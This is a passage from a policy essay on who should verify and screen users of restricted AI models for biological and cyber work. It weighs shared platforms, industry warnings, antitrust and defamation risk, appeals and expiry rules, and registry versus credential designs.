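Carter and Butchello propose shared platforms for biological tools that would verify users for small developers. Each platform would include both the computers that run the tools and the organization that takes responsibility for access to them, so it would also write license terms and monitor use. A user could pass one check and then compare several similar tools.

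They sort tools into four risk levels. Anyone could use or download a model at the lowest level, such as one that predicts whether two proteins will interact. The highest level includes models trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data. Downloading such a model would again require more evidence than running it through the platform.

Responsibility is clearer with a platform than with a credential, because the organization that admits a user can also watch what the user does and end their access. It helps if the organization already knows its users. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own biological AI tools. But a platform acts as a central register for everything it hosts, so one mistaken refusal could shut a researcher out of all those tools. A platform is also expensive to build and maintain.

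Large AI companies have less need for such a host, though Amazon's Bedrock already provides part of this service commercially. The drawback for Anthropic is that it doesn't receive the traffic Amazon stores.

### What AI companies already tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts that could serve both attackers and defenders.

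The agreement also limits what a company may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, which include building profiles of attackers "solely for safety and security purposes". Its list of information that members may share includes "potential threat actors", but neither list mentions applicants whom a company has refused. A member could probably warn the others about a gang that had hijacked accounts, but it is less clear whether it could name an applicant whose website looked fake.

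Companies also share warnings outside the Forum. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Apart from one case of illicit copying, the published cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Fable or Mythos class. A warning about someone's behavior on an ordinary account could therefore help another deployer judge that person's application for a stronger model. ProMarket reports plans for another center that would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors.

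When deployers only exchange warnings, each remains responsible for its own decisions. The main problem is that companies may not share what they find, because a company that catches an impostor has no general duty to tell its rivals. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. Its channel reaches only members so far, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

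### Why a refusal is harder to share than a jailbreak

Another company can test a reported jailbreak for itself, but a decision to refuse a customer is a judgment about a person or business, and sharing it can cause legal trouble even when the judgment is right.

Competition law is one reason, because US courts may treat an agreement among rivals not to serve a customer as an illegal boycott. Exchanging facts is safer. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to share information about customers who obtained cement by fraud, since each maker could still decide for itself how to respond. By that reasoning, a deployer could probably tell others that the impostor had submitted a forged hospital contract. Four deployers that promised in advance to ban anyone on a common list would take a larger legal risk.

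Companies have little current guidance on what collaboration competition law allows. According to the American Action Forum, a policy research group, US competition authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026. In June 2026, the director of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that the industry needed clear guidance on which security information it could share (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The lawyer Evan Miller partly disagrees, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

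Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, introduced in July 2026, would give companies more certainty about some warnings. It would let them share threat information about defined AI security risks, such as the theft or weaponization of American models by adversaries. Companies would have to prove they qualified for the bill's protection and notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action. Boycotts would remain illegal, so the bill might protect a warning about the impostor but not an agreement to refuse him.

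A precedent is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, although ArcaMax reports that political objections have helped delay its long-term renewal. AI companies have also sought an exemption that would let them slow development together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request "a ruse", and the Trump administration has called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. These critics object to a coordinated slowdown, not to warnings about forged contracts, but their distrust could make any exemption harder to pass.

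Defamation is another risk. In 1976, the credit-reporting company Dun & Bradstreet mistakenly told five subscribers that a Vermont builder had filed for bankruptcy. The builder sued, and in 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 award. US law often protects good-faith warnings between businesses with a common interest, but a sender can lose that protection by acting maliciously or telling people who have no need to know. A deployer would be safer reporting that a hospital denied signing a contract than calling the applicant a criminal.

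In the EU, the sender and each recipient would also need a legal basis for handling the data. Allegations of crime may get extra protection, and companies generally have to tell people that they hold such data about them. Telling an impostor this could alert them before the other deployers have finished investigating.

### How one mistake spreads

In the earlier illustration of 10,000 honest firms and ten deployers, about 1,800 firms received at least one refusal. If the deployers honored one another's refusals automatically, all 1,800 would lose access everywhere, compared with about 200 under a central registry with the same error rate.

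The shared list does worse because a firm has to satisfy all ten gatekeepers, and any one of them can bar it from the rest. For the same reason, the list would be extremely effective against impostors, but it would also shut out many legitimate users.

Deployers can avoid most of this damage by treating a warning as a reason to investigate. If each of the other nine deployers reviewed the evidence and wrongly agreed with the refusal one time in ten, an honest firm would lose about one more account on average instead of nine. Sharing only confirmed misuse would also help, because many refusals have innocent causes, such as an unreadable photograph or a missing document. Singapore's COSMIC system for banks already has a similar safeguard.

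### Notice, reasons, appeal and expiry

Credit reporting has dealt with the same problem for decades. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that rejects someone because of a credit report must tell them and identify the agency that supplied it. The person can see the file and dispute errors, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate. Most negative information expires after seven years. The law protects individuals rather than companies and may not apply to a list of AI users, but it shows that a shared list can have enforceable rules.

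Cifas, a British nonprofit, runs a database in which banks and other businesses record fraud. A member can record a case only if its evidence is strong enough to support a report to the police. A person who disputes a record complains first to the member that made it and can then go to Cifas. Most records last up to six years.

An AI list would need faster appeals and, for many entries, earlier expiry. The security firm can't wait 30 days if its hospital test is next week. A deployer could, for instance, post a temporary warning at once, but the warning would expire automatically unless the deployer produced evidence within two working days. A refusal that concerns one ability should also expire when an open-weight model can do the same thing, since the refusal no longer protects anyone. Evidence that someone has attacked a hospital should stay on the list longer.

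The notice should state who made the entry, which facts it rests on and how to challenge them. It need not reveal how the deployer detected the problem, because that information would help an impostor more than an honest firm. The appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and can correct the entry everywhere. Otherwise, the firm would have to persuade each deployer separately that the first one was wrong. Chew's design would also require an appeals process, training for reviewers and regular checks on whether some groups fare worse than others.

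### Who should carry each duty?

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman examined a more general version of this question in *Gatekeepers* (1986): when should the law hold someone liable for failing to stop another person's wrongdoing? A gatekeeper, in this account, is a private party that can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't approve false accounts. Kraakman argued that liability makes sense under four conditions:

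- Penalties against the wrongdoers themselves do not deter enough serious misconduct.
- The gatekeeper lacks a sufficient reason of its own to intervene.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, even if wrongdoers look for alternatives.
- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Restricted AI abilities plausibly meet the first two conditions. Police often can't reach a ransomware gang abroad, and most of the damage from an attack falls on the victim rather than the deployer. The third condition fails for any task an open-weight model can do equally well. A legal duty to screen users is therefore easier to justify for abilities that only closed models have.

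Kraakman wrote about private parties, so a government registry doesn't fit the theory exactly. The same practical questions still apply: can the registry detect and prevent the harm at acceptable cost, and does it have reason to?

| Function | Candidate the test favors | Main reason | How close it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Government, for minimum standards | Deployers profit from sales and bear only part of the harm | Fairly close, because deployers know their models better |
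| Verifying identity | A central registry | One check costs less and can reveal repeat applications | Clear on cost, closer on the risk of a breach |
| Deciding eligibility | The deployer, apart from official exclusion lists | It can match the user's purpose to the model's abilities | Very close |
| Monitoring use | The deployer | It normally has the requests and answers | Not close |
| Revoking access | The deployer for its own accounts, a central body for wider bans | The deployer sees misuse first, but cannot close accounts elsewhere | Clear for one account, close for a ban everywhere |

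Kraakman also distinguished "bouncers", who keep wrongdoers out, from "chaperones", who supervise a continuing relationship. A deployer can do both. A registry can keep wrongdoers out, but it is poorly placed to supervise people because it doesn't see what they do after it admits them.

The arguments for deployers and for government are most evenly balanced on who should decide eligibility, because neither has quite the right incentives. A deployer may be too generous to a large customer because it earns money from them, but it loses little by refusing a small one. An official may be blamed for admitting an attacker but get no credit for helping a hospital. The case for government is stronger for a few exceptionally dangerous models, where officials would have fewer applications to review and secret intelligence might matter. It is weaker for routine security work, where a delay could do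 more harm than an occasional mistake.

When a deployer runs the model, the compute provider does not come first for any of the five functions. When a customer runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the provider is the only available gatekeeper, but it usually can't tell security testing from an attack. The test supports a narrow duty to refuse customers on exclusion lists and respond to credible complaints, but not a duty to judge every small customer's activity.

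### The security firm and the impostor in three systems

Suppose the six-person firm and the impostor each want access to the same restricted ability from four deployers. In the third system below, one issuer reviews each applicant and gives those it approves a credential like KYR-Bio. Each deployer makes its own final decision and monitors its own users.

| | Separate deployers | Central registry | Shared credential with local monitoring |
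|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | Four full reviews | One full review and four quick lookups | One full review and four short local checks |
| Data disclosed | The full file goes to each deployer or its vendor | The full file goes to the government, and deployers learn the result | The full file goes to the issuer, and deployers see a pseudonym, permitted uses and expiry date |
| One wrongful admission | The impostor gets one account | The impostor can use all four | The impostor can try all four, but a deployer may still refuse |
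| One wrongful refusal | The firm loses one supplier | The firm loses all four until it wins an appeal | A deployer's refusal costs one supplier; an issuer's may cost all four |
| Speed of revocation | Immediate at one deployer, but the others may never hear | Fast everywhere once officials decide | Immediate at one deployer, and minutes elsewhere once the issuer acts |

How well the shared credential keeps impostors out depends on how much checking the deployers still do. Suppose there are four deployers, the issuer wrongly approves 10 percent of impostors, and each deployer's own check independently stops half of those. An impostor then has a 5 percent chance of getting an account with any particular deployer and a 9 percent chance of getting one with at least one of the four. That second figure would be 19 percent with four separate checks that each wrongly admit 5 percent, and 5 percent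 with a central registry that has the same error rate. If the deployers relied on the issuer alone, it would be 10 percent, and an impostor who was approved could get accounts with all four.

Suppose the impostor gets accounts with all four deployers, and one catches him attacking a bank. Under separate screening, that deployer closes his account, but he can keep using the other three unless it warns them. With a registry, the deployer sends the evidence to officials, who may need days to decide. A shared issuer could take as long, but it can also mark a credential "suspended". In Chew's prototype, a provider's copy of the status list can be no more than five minutes old, so a suspension could take effect within minutes while a person reviewed the case.

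The same speed could hurt the honest firm. If a deployer mistook the firm's authorized hospital test for an attack, a suspension could stop its work with all four models within minutes. If each deployer decided separately, the firm could keep using the other three. But with shared checks, if the firm showed the issuer the hospital's permission, one decision could restore its access to all four.

The credential also protects privacy less when an alert has to be reviewed. The issuer normally can't see the firm's prompts, but it may need to read some of them to decide whether the alert was justified. Those prompts could describe unpatched weaknesses in the hospital's network, so the firm might prefer to leave the review to the deployer, which already has them, rather than share them with a new organization.

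### Objections from both sides

Opponents of a central register can argue that these designs would recreate one. If every deployer accepts only one issuer, or automatically honors one exclusion list, a refused user can't get access from any deployer. The practical effect on the user is much the same whether the government or a private body keeps the list. A private list may offer fewer protections, since the Privacy Act and the constitutional limits on government decisions generally don't apply to it.

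Several issuers would reduce this danger but bring back the weakest-link problem. If the impostor can apply to three independent issuers, each with a 5 percent chance of approving him, his chance of getting a credential rises to 14 percent. Deployers would need to agree on which issuers were careful enough, and that agreement could itself exclude newcomers.

*The Glasswing Standard*, a proposal debated on an online forum, would give a standard group of organizations early access to each new model so that they can assess it and repair vulnerable software. One commenter objects that the trusted organizations would be those that already have power or know someone who does, and that attackers have more reason than busy defenders to learn how to pass a check. The author replies that a few months of early access is a small advantage, that deployers can monitor a few dozen organizations more easily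 than the whole public, and that governments already vet people for security clearances. The commenter answers that those clearances depend on far more intrusive investigations of individuals.

The author's reply is more convincing for a short preview than for lasting restrictions. A hospital that receives a model two months late can eventually catch up, but a small security firm that never qualifies for the shared credential could lose its clients to larger competitors.

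Supporters of public control object instead that private sharing lets companies write the rules. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulatory bodies, rather than developers, to administer access. Under their proposal, models for learning would be open, more capable research tools would require registration and monitoring, and the strongest systems would be limited to vetted organizations and purposes. They argue that developers can classify their own models quickly but without independent verification, while legal thresholds have authority but are slow and crude. They therefore prefer that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, define the tiers and certify each model's tier.

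That proposal is a better answer to who should set the criteria than to who should judge each applicant. An institute could decide that only vetted users should have access to a cyber model without knowing whether a hospital has hired the six-person firm. It could also set minimum terms for the issuers and shared lists, including deadlines for appeals, and inspect a sample of their decisions. Companies would then still make most individual decisions, but they could no longer deny a refused applicant a hearing.
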